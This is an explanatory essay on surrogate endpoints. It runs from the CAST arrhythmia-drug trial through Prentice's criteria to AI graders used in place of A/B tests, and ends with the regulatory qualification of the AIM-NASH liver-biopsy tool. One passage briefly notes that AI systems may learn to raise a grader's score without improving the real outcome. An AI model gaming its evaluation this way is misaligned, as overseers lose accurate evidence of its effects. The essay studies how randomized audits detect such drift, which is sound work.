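Many people who survive a heart attack have premature heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies* (Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) recounts how the US Food and Drug Administration approved three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. Patients with such heartbeats died of cardiac complications almost four times as often as others, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. *Preliminary report* (1989) acknowledged that it was still unknown whether they did.

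The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial set out to test this. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 27 clinical centers began enrolling heart attack survivors in June 1987. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient, and only patients who responded entered the trial. About half of them then received an active drug and the rest a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing which. In April 1989 the trial dropped encainide and flecainide because too many of the patients taking them had died. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* gives the final figures for these two drugs, after an average of 10 months:

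| | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate. The trial continued with moricizine until August 1991, when excess deaths ended that part early too.

The heart recordings correctly showed that the drugs suppressed premature beats, so a more accurate count, whether by a cardiologist or an AI grader, would only have made the wrong conclusion more convincing. The beat count is a valid surrogate only if a drug that reduces the beats also reduces deaths, and counting more accurately cannot establish that. Molenberghs and colleagues blame failures of this kind mainly on the belief that an association between two measures is enough to make one a surrogate for the other.

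Everyday use of the drugs had not revealed the problem. The manufacturers' records covered more than 3,000 patients and showed no sign of it, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1990). Nonfatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were equally common in both groups of the trial, so they didn't reveal it either. The trial revealed the problem only by comparing deaths with those in a placebo group. Similarly, a liver biopsy score might not predict later liver failure, and an alignment score might not predict a model's behavior after release.

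### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition in the same year. A measure is a surrogate if a valid test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, list the four criteria that researchers use to check this:

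1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate is related to the true outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

The fourth criterion, which is central to the definition, fails when a treatment affects the outcome other than through the surrogate. If encainide had affected survival only through premature beats, and fewer of them meant less risk, suppressing them would have prevented deaths. The drug must have done harm in some other way, although the final report could not explain how.

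A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, a grader's score that predicts the effect of rewording an AI agent's instructions may not predict the effect of replacing its model.

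The fourth criterion can also make a surrogate hard to define. Prentice considers trials of breast cancer screening that count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it excludes are hardly ever fatal, but narrow enough that women with advanced cancer face the same risk of death whether or not they had been screened.

Critics found the criteria hard to apply. The second requires a clear effect on the true outcome, but a trial that has already shown one has little need for a surrogate. Buyse and colleagues tested the time until cancer progressed as a surrogate for survival, using two large trials of ovarian cancer treatments. The effect on survival fell just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.079), so the surrogate formally failed, even though it tracked survival closely.

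The fourth criterion has the opposite problem, because it requires a test to find no remaining effect. A small trial may find none simply because it is small. In 1992 Laurence Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect on the outcome after adjusting for the surrogate / unadjusted effect on the outcome)

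In the ovarian cancer trials this "proportion" was 134 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 73 to 195 percent. It exceeded 100 percent because the effect changed sign after adjustment. Other critics doubted on biological grounds that any surrogate would capture the whole effect of a treatment.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still make outcomes worse, which is called the surrogate paradox. Suppose the company with the purchasing agent wants customers to return fewer purchases. It has a grader that labels each message to a customer as clear or unclear, without error.

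| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that are clear | 60% | 90% |
| Purchases returned after a clear message | 5% | 11% |
| Purchases returned after an unclear message | 15% | 21% |
| All purchases returned | 9% | 12% |

With both versions, customers who get a clear message return fewer purchases. The new version writes many more clear messages, yet returns go up. This could happen if, for example, it keeps its messages short by leaving out compatibility warnings. The company would have predicted from the old version's data that returns would fall to 6 percent. Checking the labels would not have revealed the mistake, because they were all correct.

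### Comparing effects across many trials

One trial gives one effect on the surrogate and one effect on the outcome, which says little about whether the two usually go together. Buyse and colleagues therefore use many trials and treat each as a single data point. If *a* is a treatment's true effect on the surrogate and *b* its true effect on the outcome, the simplest version of their measure is

trial-level *R*² = covariance(*a*, *b*)² / (variance(*a*) × variance(*b*))

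A trial-level *R*² of 1 means that the treatment effect on the surrogate determines the effect on the outcome, and 0 means that it does not help predict that effect linearly. The individual-level *R*² measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome are associated among patients, after adjusting for differences between trials and treatments.

For ovarian cancer, Buyse and colleagues had data on 1,194 patients but only four trials, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate unit, which gave 50 units. The trial-level *R*² was about 0.94 and the individual-level *R*² was 0.89, and they accepted time to progression as a surrogate for survival. The practical gain was modest because most patients died within a year of progression.

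They also studied an eye disease, using 36 centers from one trial. The surrogate was the change in patients' vision after six months, and the outcome was the change after a year. The trial-level *R*² was only 0.69 and the individual-level *R*² 0.48, too low for them to accept the surrogate, even though both measurements came from the same eye test on the same patients.

A surrogate can predict individual patients' outcomes well but treatment effects badly. *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) describes earlier trials in which patients whose tumors shrank lived longer, but a treatment's effect on shrinkage was a very poor guide to its effect on survival. Shrinkage could therefore help a doctor tell a patient what to expect, but it could not show which treatment was better.

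It is hard to say how high a trial-level *R*² should be. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a more practical figure, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would predict a nonzero effect on the true outcome. The 2008 study calculated it for early colorectal cancer from ten trials with 10,255 patients, using the time until the cancer returned or the patient died as the surrogate. The threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.93, meaning a new treatment would have to cut the rate of recurrence or death by at least 7 percent for us to predict an effect on survival. Since a new trial only estimates that reduction, the whole confidence interval for its hazard ratio should lie below 0.93.

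For advanced colorectal cancer, the study calculated a threshold of 0.86 from ten trials with 3,089 patients. Leaving out a single trial of 150 patients lowered the threshold to 0.77 and the correlation between the two effects from 0.99 to 0.74. A threshold based on ten trials can therefore depend heavily on one of them. The threshold also applies to new treatments only if they behave like the old ones, and according to the study, newer biological drugs work quite differently from the chemotherapy it analyzed.

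### Four claims about a grader

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this approach to AI products. Software teams often evaluate a change with an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one and compares the results. An AI grader can score sample outputs from both versions much sooner. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, treats each change as a trial, the grader's score as the surrogate and the A/B test's result as the true outcome.

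The main example is a customer-support agent. The grader judges whether a reply resolves the customer's problem correctly. The outcome that matters is whether the problem is really solved, with no transfer to a human and no further contact within seven days. People make four different claims about the validity of such a grader:

| Level | Question for the support agent | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
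| Output | Does the grader label a reply as a person would? | Agreement with human labels |
| Cross-system | Does it rank different models as people would? | Benchmark scores compared with people's preferences |
| Unit | Does a change affect a customer's outcome only through the score? | Score and outcome for the same customers |
| Trial | Does a change's effect on the score predict its effect on the outcome? | Both effects for many past changes |

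Kappa, sensitivity and specificity all concern the output level, but a team that wants to release a change without an A/B test needs evidence at the trial level. Prentice's criteria correspond to the unit level, which teams can rarely check because the grader scores sample replies while the outcomes come from live customers.

Schultzberg proves that a grader can be valid at the unit level and useless at the trial level, or the reverse. In an example of the first case, each change raises the average score by either 1 or 2 points. Within each change, the outcome depends only on the score, as Prentice requires. But the link between score and outcome differs from change to change, so that half the changes improve the outcome by 1 point and half worsen it by 1 point, regardless of the gain in score. The size of that gain therefore doesn't predict whether a change helped.

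The reverse can happen when each change has exactly the same effect on the average score as on the average outcome, but individual scores are noisy. Two customers with the same score can then have different expected outcomes if they used different versions, so Prentice's fourth criterion fails even though the effect on the score perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome.

### How noise hides a good surrogate

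To estimate trial-level *R*², a team needs a record of past changes with both effects. Each effect is an estimate from a limited sample, and the noise in these estimates makes the relationship look weaker than it is:

observed *R*² = true *R*² × reliability of the grader's effects × reliability of the A/B tests' effects

Reliability is the variance of the true effects divided by the total variance, which is the ratio classical test theory uses for scores. In Schultzberg's example, the grader's true effects have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, so the reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. For the A/B tests, both variances are 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. A true *R*² of 0.6 then appears as 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24, and a team might discard a useful grader.

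Teams can correct for noise by subtracting its variance, which they can calculate from their sample sizes, before computing *R*². Schultzberg simulated records of 200 past changes with a true *R*² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation. On average, the uncorrected estimates were 0.37 too low and the corrected ones were 0.03 too high. A single corrected estimate was still typically off by about 0.17.

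The correction can also make a grader look too good. It assumes that the errors in the two effects are unrelated, which may not hold if the grader scores the same conversations that the A/B test measures. With an error correlation of 0.3, the estimate averaged 0.86 when the true *R*² was 0.6. The estimate can also be too high if the record includes only changes that had already passed some check by the grader. The scores in such a record vary so little that the correction can remove more variance than there is, and in one of Schultzberg's examples the estimate was 1.

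Mixing different kinds of change can also make a score look more predictive than it is. Schultzberg gives an example in which the *R*² between score and outcome is zero within each of two kinds of change but 0.81 when they are combined, because one kind does better on both measures on average. Comparing a benchmark with human preferences across very different models is an extreme case of such mixing, so a high correlation there is weak evidence that the benchmark predicts the effects of small changes to one product.

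### Ship, kill or test

Schultzberg's rule uses the past record to estimate the probability that a new change fails to improve the outcome, given the grader's result. If that probability is at most 10 percent, the team ships the change. If the probability that the change does improve the outcome is at most 10 percent, the team drops it, or "kills" it. Everything in between goes to an A/B test. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, the team should ship when the grader's result is at least

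*m*ₛ + (*z*√*v* − *m*ₒ) × *A*/*C*

Here *m*ₛ and *m*ₒ are the average effects of past changes on the score and on the outcome, and *C* is the covariance of the two effects. *A* is the variance of the true effects on the score plus the noise in the new result. The remaining uncertainty about the outcome, *v*, is the variance of the true effects on the outcome minus *C*²/*A*, and *z* is 1.28 for a 10 percent risk. For the support agent, the threshold is

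0.5 + (1.28 × √0.0468 − 0.05) × 5/0.465 = 2.94 percentage points

This is the surrogate threshold effect, adapted to a chosen level of risk. The threshold for dropping a change is −3.02 points. With these thresholds, the team ships 14 percent of changes, drops 6 percent and tests the other 80 percent, so with a trial-level *R*² of 0.6 it avoids only a fifth of the A/B tests. The shipping threshold falls to 1.85 points if *R*² is 0.9 and rises to 4.84 if it is 0.3.

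These figures assume that the team knows the true averages and variances. In practice the team must estimate them, and estimates from a short record can be misleading. With a risk limit of 5 percent, the rule exceeded the limit in 20 percent of simulated records of 100 changes and in 6 percent of records of 400.

The formula's guarantee also depends on the normal distribution. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes belonged to a hidden group in which the score predicted the outcome less well. The estimate of *R*² was about right, but 26 percent of the shipped changes failed to help, when the guaranteed limit was 10 percent. A team could easily have such a group in its record without knowing it, so the guarantee deserves less confidence than its precision suggests.

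### A gain that looks like a loss

The rule also works only if the grader treats the old and new versions alike. This condition would fail if, for example, the share of good replies rose from 63 to 65 percent but the new version's style made the grader miss slightly more of them.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 63% | 65% |
| Grader's sensitivity | 90% | 87% |
| Grader's specificity | 95% | 95% |
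| Good replies that pass | 0.63 × 0.90 = 56.70% | 0.65 × 0.87 = 56.55% |
| Bad replies that pass | 0.37 × 0.05 = 1.85% | 0.35 × 0.05 = 1.75% |
| All replies that pass | 58.55% | 58.30% |

A real gain of 2.0 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. If sensitivity had stayed at 90 percent, the grader would have shown a gain of 1.7 points, which is the real gain multiplied by Youden's *J* (0.85). This shrinkage does no harm if it is the same for every change. A difference in sensitivity between versions is much worse because it can make a real gain look like a loss.

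A grader's error rates can differ between versions, and favoritism toward a model family is one known cause. If the team knows only that the rates differ by at most 3 points, the real effect could be anywhere from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2. To narrow that range, people have to label replies from both versions, which is also how to avoid the errors that Fiedler found with a shared calibration.

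### A test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from the website Upworthy, which tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers and counted clicks. Excluding tests with faulty randomization or too few views left 183 experiments, each comparing two headlines. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it told readers what they would get without holding back the point to make them click.

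Both measurements were fairly precise, with a reliability of 0.93 for the grader's effects and 0.74 for the effects on clicks, so noise could have hidden only about a third of the true *R*². Even after correcting for noise, *R*² was just 0.023. The shipping threshold was 134 points, more than the 100-point scale allows, so the rule approved nothing and sent all 183 changes to an A/B test. Schultzberg also divided the experiments into ten types of headline change, with 9 to 27 experiments each, and found no clear relationship in any of them.

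The grader rated how informative a headline was, while the outcome was how many people clicked on it. A headline that withholds information may attract clicks for that reason, so the weak relationship between ratings and clicks is not surprising, and it doesn't show that graders in general fail to predict outcomes. The experiment shows that a reading can be precise but useless for a particular decision. The rule was right not to approve changes without evidence, but because it never approved any, the data could not test whether its approvals are safe.

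### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, address the related problem of how to use a cheap grader in place of an expensive measure. They had five language model configurations answer each of 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Three used the same Llama model, two with identical instructions and one with different instructions. A fourth used a larger Llama model, and the fifth gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap grader, and they treated scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, as correct.

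The method collects expensive scores for a small share of the answers and fits a curve that predicts those scores from the cheap ones. The curve can also account for the answer's length. The method then uses the curve to convert every cheap score into a predicted expensive one, and corrects the average of these predictions as prediction-powered inference does.

| | Raw cheap scores | Calibrated scores |
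|---|---|---|
| Pairs of configurations in the right order | 91% | 94% |
| 95% intervals that contained the correct value | 0% | About 95% |

The method put 99 percent of pairs in the right order when it used nearly all the prompts, with expensive scores for only 5 percent of answers. Scoring cost about $4 instead of $55. Calibration improved the ranking only a little, but it made the intervals usable.

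Landesberg and Narayan also test whether the curve still works for each new configuration. They collect some expensive scores for it, ideally 50 to 200, and check whether the average prediction error is zero. The larger model and the two variants of the original configuration passed. The unhelpful configuration failed because the curve overestimated its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. It still came last in the ranking, but the method does not report a score for it.

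This check could catch a grader that treats two versions differently, although 200 labels may be too few to detect small differences. A rough calculation for the support-agent example gives an average error of about 2 points, with a standard error of nearly the same size, so the check would usually miss that error.

In Schultzberg's terms, these results support validity at the output and cross-system levels, because one AI grader can reproduce another's scores and rank five configurations in nearly the same order. The study has no data on what happened to users, so it provides no evidence at the unit or trial level. Five configurations would also be far too few to estimate a trial-level *R*².

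Landesberg and Narayan point out that human raters or business results would normally take GPT-5's place. A company that used real outcomes would have much stronger evidence, but it would first have to give each new version to some customers and wait for the results.

### Why the real outcome still needs measuring

Once an institution trusts a surrogate, it usually stops measuring the outcome, because it adopted the surrogate to avoid that work. It then can't tell if the surrogate stops predicting the outcome. Under Schultzberg's rule, the support team runs A/B tests only on changes that the grader scores between −3.0 and +2.9 points. Changes with higher scores go straight to customers. If these large gains in score no longer led to solved problems, the tests on the other changes might not show it.

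Schultzberg proves that better analysis cannot close this gap in the data. For any failure rate among the shipped changes, from 0 to 100 percent, some pattern of effects fits the remaining A/B tests equally well. A university that admitted students by an AI-marked exam would have a similar problem, because it would never find out how the rejected applicants would have done.

A surrogate is especially likely to fail when people, or the AI systems they train, learn to raise the score without improving the outcome. Schultzberg simulated this for a team that considers 150 changes per round and ships about 19 of them on the grader's result alone. From the seventh round on, large gains in the true score brought smaller and smaller benefits and eventually did harm. The share of shipped changes that failed to help rose to 31 percent, about three times the promised limit. A statistical monitor of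 the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of simulations.

The solution is to randomly pick some of the changes that the team would ship without a test and A/B test them anyway. These tests can run while most customers already have the new version. In the simulation, auditing 40 percent of these changes revealed the problem in 96 percent of runs, typically three or four rounds after it began. The team then went back to testing everything. The number of harmful changes shipped after the seventh round fell from 59 to 23 per run.

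Staff have to choose the changes to audit at random, because if they audited only the ones that looked suspicious, they would learn little about the rest. The team should also work out what result it expects before the audits start. For the support agent, it expects shipped changes to improve the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average. A clear shortfall would mean that the score no longer predicts the outcome as it used to.

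The heart drug trial served much the same purpose as a planned audit, since it measured deaths after the FDA had approved the drugs based on a surrogate measure. But it began only after doctors had been prescribing some of them, while a planned audit would have started when the drugs were approved.

Audits work best for institutions that make many similar decisions. In Schultzberg's simulation, the team audited about eight changes per round and typically needed more than 25 audited changes to detect the failure. A company that releases five versions of its purchasing agent a year would take over five years to collect that many, even if it audited every release. It would do better to keep measuring returns and complaints for each version and use the grader only to decide which versions are worth trying.

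## Getting an AI reading accepted as a trial endpoint

Drug regulators in Europe and the United States have accepted an AI tool for scoring a trial endpoint. The tool, AIM-NASH, grades liver biopsies in trials for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly called NASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. A European Medicines Agency (EMA) committee adopted a favorable opinion on the tool in February 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualified it in December 2025 and called it the first AI drug development tool to reach that status (FDA, 2025). Its developer, the Boston company PathAI, now calls it AIM-MASH.

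Qualification means a regulator has agreed in advance to a method for a stated use. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has qualified an AI tool for measuring non-alcoholic steatohepatitis histology. When it announced the decision, EMA explained that its committee can now accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid in future applications. Most of the public evidence comes from EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025).

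### Disagreement among pathologists

Pathologists grade a MASH biopsy for steatosis (fat) and lobular inflammation, each from 0 to 3, ballooning (swelling of damaged liver cells) from 0 to 2, and fibrosis (scarring) from 0 to 4, where 4 is cirrhosis. The first three grades add up to an activity score from 0 to 8. Trials typically admit patients with an activity score of at least 4, and a common measure of success is an improvement of at least one fibrosis stage. A single point can therefore decide whether a patient enters a trial or counts as having responded to the drug.

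Pathologists scoring the same slide often differ by a point. In a 2020 study by Davison and colleagues, which EMA cites, readers agreed on the fibrosis stage only 51 percent of the time. For lobular inflammation, the kappa between a pathologist's first and second readings was 0.23. EMA considers that study close to a worst case, since earlier studies found kappas between readers of 0.75 to 0.84 for fibrosis. Even in those studies, agreement on inflammation and ballooning was only moderate.

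Such errors make a drug's effect look smaller and harder to detect. Suppose a drug truly helps 30 percent of patients and a placebo helps 15 percent, and the readings have 75 percent sensitivity and 75 percent specificity. The trial would then record response rates of 40 and 32.5 percent, a difference of 7.5 points instead of 15. Detecting the smaller difference would take more than five times as many patients.

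Trials usually deal with the problem by having two pathologists read each slide and a third settle disagreements. AIM-NASH is meant to replace that panel with software and one pathologist. One set of neural networks, trained on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists, marks the features on the slide image. Another set, trained on scores from ten pathologists, turns the pattern of features into scores. During training it estimated how high or low each of the ten tended to score, and it leaves those tendencies out when scoring new slides, much as a Rasch model separates a rater's severity from the quality of an essay.

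### The agreed context of use

The context of use covers selecting patients and evaluating results in phase 2 and phase 3 trials. It describes the tool as "an aid to a single central pathologist", who takes "an active role in its interpretation by accepting or rejecting each" of the four scores. The pathologist must first look for other findings and confirm that the sample is good enough to score. The tool "should be used with slides scanned with the Aperio AT2 scanner", the only model for which PathAI had validated it.

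PathAI had once sought a stronger claim for the scores, proposing them to the FDA as a "Histologic-based Surrogate Endpoint" in the title of its *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)*. The wording agreed in Europe calls them a disease activity biomarker, which is a claim about the present state of the liver, not about what will happen to the patient. EMA also left the final endpoint of progression to cirrhosis out of the context of use because the validation had not been designed to confirm that use.

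### The validation stages

PathAI tested the tool in seven stages:

| Stage | Question | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Does the tool agree with pathologists? | 632 cases from one drug trial | It agreed with their consensus more than they agreed with each other |
| Held-out test | Does it still agree on other trials? | 250 cases from two trials | Kappas of 0.49 to 0.70 with the consensus, and 0.39 to 0.65 between pathologists |
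| Integration | Does it give the same scores in the trial software? | 20 sets of slides | Equivalent scores, after a fix for one sample that the software had processed twice |
| Platform | Can pathologists diagnose from a screen as well as from glass? | 159 cases | Agreement with the reference of 0.743 on screen and 0.745 on glass |
| Analytical validation | How accurate and repeatable is the tool alone? | 607 samples, and about 145 for repeatability | See below |
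| Overlays | Do its colored maps mark the right tissue? | 160 image frames per feature | One of the targets missed |
| Clinical validation | How accurate is a pathologist who uses the tool? | 1,501 cases | See below |

The first two results are biased in the tool's favor, because agreement with a consensus tends to be higher than agreement between two individuals. PathAI also had not written down its acceptance criteria before the internal test. The later accuracy studies are stronger evidence because they compared both the tool and individual pathologists with the same panel, using criteria set in advance.

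The study missed its target for ballooning. PathAI required the lower end of the confidence interval for each feature to exceed 85 percent. For ballooning, the maps succeeded in 87 percent of frames, but the interval ran from 83 to 91 percent. One of the three evaluating pathologists had counted a group of cells as ballooned, while the other two and the tool had not. EMA concluded that the study had formally failed but accepted the result because the maps only show pathologists where to look.

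### Testing for non-inferiority

A non-inferiority test asks whether a new method is worse than the existing one by more than a margin fixed beforehand. Here the test compared linearly weighted kappas:

difference = kappa of tool with panel − average kappa of individual pathologists with panel

The tool is non-inferior if the whole 95 percent interval for the difference lies above −0.1, and superior if it lies above zero. The panel consisted of two expert liver pathologists and a third who broke ties without knowing how the others had scored. At least three other pathologists read each slide on their own. In the analytical validation, the tool worked without a pathologist:

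| Feature | Individual pathologists | Tool alone | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.724 | 0.679 | −0.045 (−0.095 to 0.006) |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.402 | 0.412 | 0.010 (−0.063 to 0.104) |
| Ballooning | 0.430 | 0.597 | 0.168 (0.098 to 0.252) |
| Fibrosis | 0.630 | 0.654 | 0.024 (−0.023 to 0.088) |

The tool was superior for ballooning and non-inferior for the rest, although steatosis passed by only 0.005. The clinical validation then tested the full procedure, in which six expert pathologists used the tool. The last column gives the tool's kappa without them:

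| Feature | Individual pathologists | Pathologist with tool | Difference (95% interval) | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) | 0.675 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) | 0.636 |

*Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (2024), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports that pathologists with the tool were superior for inflammation and ballooning and non-inferior for steatosis and fibrosis.

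The tool became superior for inflammation because the pathologists did worse on the second set of slides, so this result needs some care. The tool's kappa was almost identical in the two studies (0.412 and 0.416), while that of the individual pathologists fell from 0.402 to 0.297. EMA questioned the drop, and PathAI attributed it to the larger and more varied set. The result for ballooning is more convincing, since the tool outperformed the pathologists by a similar amount in both studies.

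The margin of 0.1 is also debatable. PathAI gave two reasons for it. The first was that people often describe kappa in bands 0.2 wide, and 0.1 is half a band. The second was that kappas between different pairs of expert pathologists had varied by 0.08 to 0.18, depending on the feature. The second reason is better, because the bands are only a convention. But a fixed margin is lenient for features on which pathologists agree poorly. Individual pathologists had a kappa of 0.297 for inflammation, so a tool with a kappa of 0.21 could have passed if it had been tested on enough slides.

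One secondary comparison, separating the two mildest fibrosis stages from the others, fell outside the margin, with a difference of −0.042 (interval −0.129 to 0.036). Only 0.9 percent of the slides showed no fibrosis, so the study had little data at the mild end of the scale. Compared with individual pathologists, pathologists using the tool recognized 9.3 percentage points more of the patients with stage 2 or 3 fibrosis but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the other patients. Trials often recruit patients at stages 2 and 3, so trials using the tool would probably admit more patients, including some whom a panel would have turned away.

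### Repeatability and the scanner

When PathAI ran the tool five times on the same images, the scores never changed. Rescanning the same glass slides did change some of them. The table shows how often scores from three scans agreed, with the agreement between pathologists for comparison:

| Feature | One scanner, three days | Three sites | Pairs of pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 93.1% | 85.6% | 70.3% |
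| Lobular inflammation | 96.3% | 84.7% | 45.3% |
| Ballooning | 95.8% | 91.2% | 55.6% |
| Fibrosis | 92.6% | 86.8% | 61.5% |

PathAI had set a goal of more than 85 percent. All four features met it on a single scanner, but across sites only ballooning was clearly above it. Every site used the same scanner model, yet the scores for three of the features still changed in roughly one comparison out of seven. That is a good reason to restrict the context of use to one scanner model until someone has tested others. In trials that measure change, if one site scans a patient's first biopsy and another scans the second, some apparent improvements will come from the scanning. EMA advises standardizing staining, scanning and image checks as far as possible, especially in trials with several laboratories.

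PathAI (2025) advertises the algorithm as "100% repeatable". That is true of repeated runs on one image, but trial investigators need to know how much the score would vary if a laboratory prepared and scanned the biopsy again.

### One pathologist in place of a panel

The main tests compared the tool with individual pathologists, but in a trial it replaces a panel. EMA therefore considered the tool's agreement with the panel more relevant than its advantage over individuals. That agreement should be compared with the agreement between two separate panels.

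PathAI approximated that comparison after the fact. It combined the individual pathologists' scores into a second consensus and checked how well that consensus agreed with the first. Pathologists using the tool agreed with the first consensus slightly less than the second consensus did, but they stayed within the 0.1 margin for every feature. In an outside study from 2021, two panels of three pathologists read the same 100 biopsies. The weighted kappas between the panels were 0.83 for steatosis and 0.71 for fibrosis, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 for pathologists with the tool. The figures for inflammation and ballooning were much closer. The two studies used different slides, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

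PathAI calls the tool "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists". The FDA's summary makes a weaker claim, which seems closer to the evidence. It says that readings made with the tool matched an expert consensus about as closely as individual pathologists' readings did. The stronger argument for replacing the panel is consistency, because different pathologists using the tool give nearly the same scores.

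PathAI also rescored several completed trials with the tool alone. In a phase 2 trial of the drug resmetirom, the share of patients whose activity score improved by at least two points was:

| Scorer | Resmetirom | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| AIM-NASH | 41% | 19% |
| Central pathologist | 56% | 26% |
| Second pathologist | 42% | 19% |

All three found a statistically significant effect. In a trial of another drug, pegbelfermin, only the tool's scores showed one. In a semaglutide trial, the tool showed a clearer relationship between dose and response but a smaller effect at the lower doses. The EMA found it reassuring that the changes went in both directions, which is evidence against a general bias in favor of drugs. But nobody compared the pegbelfermin scores with what later happened to the patients, so it remains unclear which scores were right.

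### Is the pathologist an independent check?

Both regulators rely on the pathologist's review. FDA holds pathologists "fully responsible for final interpretation". But the pathologist sees the tool's score before deciding, and the procedure makes that score hard to overrule. If the pathologist would have given a score within one point of the tool's, the tool's score stands. The tool's score is rejected and a second pathologist brought in only if the difference is two points or more.

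In the clinical validation, one-point disagreements occurred in 15 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the feature. Two-point disagreements occurred in 0.27 percent of cases for steatosis and 1.83 percent for fibrosis, or about 4 and 27 cases in 1,500. Suppose a patient starts at fibrosis stage 3, and after treatment the tool reports stage 2 while the pathologist still sees stage 3. Because the human check does not cover one-point differences, the trial records a one-stage improvement, which may be enough to meet a fibrosis endpoint.

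The kappas fit this account. Adding the pathologist raised agreement with the panel by 0.003 or less for three features and by 0.017 for fibrosis. When several pathologists used the tool on the same slides, the kappas between them were 0.91 to 1, compared with slightly below zero to 0.73 without it. Pathologists who mostly accept the tool's reading will agree with each other even if that reading is wrong.

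Some of this agreement may reflect good scores, and some may come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. The two-point rule would produce much the same pattern even if the pathologists were immune to anchoring, so the results don't show how much each factor contributed. The review is still useful for catching problems outside the score, such as a poor stain or signs of another disease.

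EMA worried that trials would score most slides primarily by AI and only the rejected ones by people. It advised drug companies to check whether the estimated drug effect changes when they use the tool's scores instead of the human ones for the rejected slides. So few slides are rejected that the estimate would rarely change. A better safeguard would be to have a pathologist score a random sample of slides, from both treatment groups and both time points, before seeing the tool's result. PathAI's monitoring plan provides part of this safeguard, since it includes tracking one-point disagreements and comparing some new cases with a fresh consensus.

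### Locked models and requalification

PathAI locked the model before the main validation, meaning it stopped training the model and froze its parameters. EMA's qualification applies only to this locked version. If the model changed after validation, the kappas would no longer apply to the tool in use.

Some changes are still allowed after locking. PathAI classes a change as major if it affects safety or effectiveness, and major changes require new validation. Its examples include new features, different equipment and a change in the context of use. EMA also counts the use of a relevant amount of new training data as a major change. PathAI later made three updates that it classed as low-risk, and EMA agreed. For two of them, PathAI based the classification partly on tests on a limited number of slides.

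Europe has no procedure for amending a qualification. A drug company that uses the tool must therefore document every change made to it since the qualification, including minor ones, in its application to sell the drug. If major changes accumulate, EMA recommends that PathAI discuss requalifying the tool, because reviewers of a single drug application could not realistically assess them all. EMA was also concerned that many small changes might add up to a large one. PathAI replied that it assesses each proposed change together with all those made since its last submission to a regulator.

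This arrangement discourages improvement, since a better model might have to go through the process again. That drawback is probably acceptable for a trial that compares biopsies taken a year or more apart, because if the tool gave worse scores for the same condition at the second biopsy, patients in both groups would seem to get worse. EMA nevertheless encourages PathAI to keep improving the model, and points out that even a locked model can lose accuracy as patients, scanners or laboratory methods change.

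### A more consistent reading of a surrogate

The outcomes that matter to patients are liver failure, cancer, transplantation and death. These take years to appear, so trials use biopsy scores, such as fibrosis stage, as a surrogate. According to PathAI, biopsy endpoints support accelerated approval in the United States and conditional approval in the European Union, which both let a drug reach patients before its long-term benefit is certain. Validating AIM-NASH against a panel shows only that the tool can reproduce the surrogate.

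Angulo and colleagues reported in a 2015 study, which EMA cites, that fibrosis was the only biopsy feature associated with patients' long-term outcomes. The tool was superior for inflammation and ballooning but only non-inferior for fibrosis. Its clearest gains in accuracy are therefore on features that, according to that study, are less useful for predicting those outcomes.

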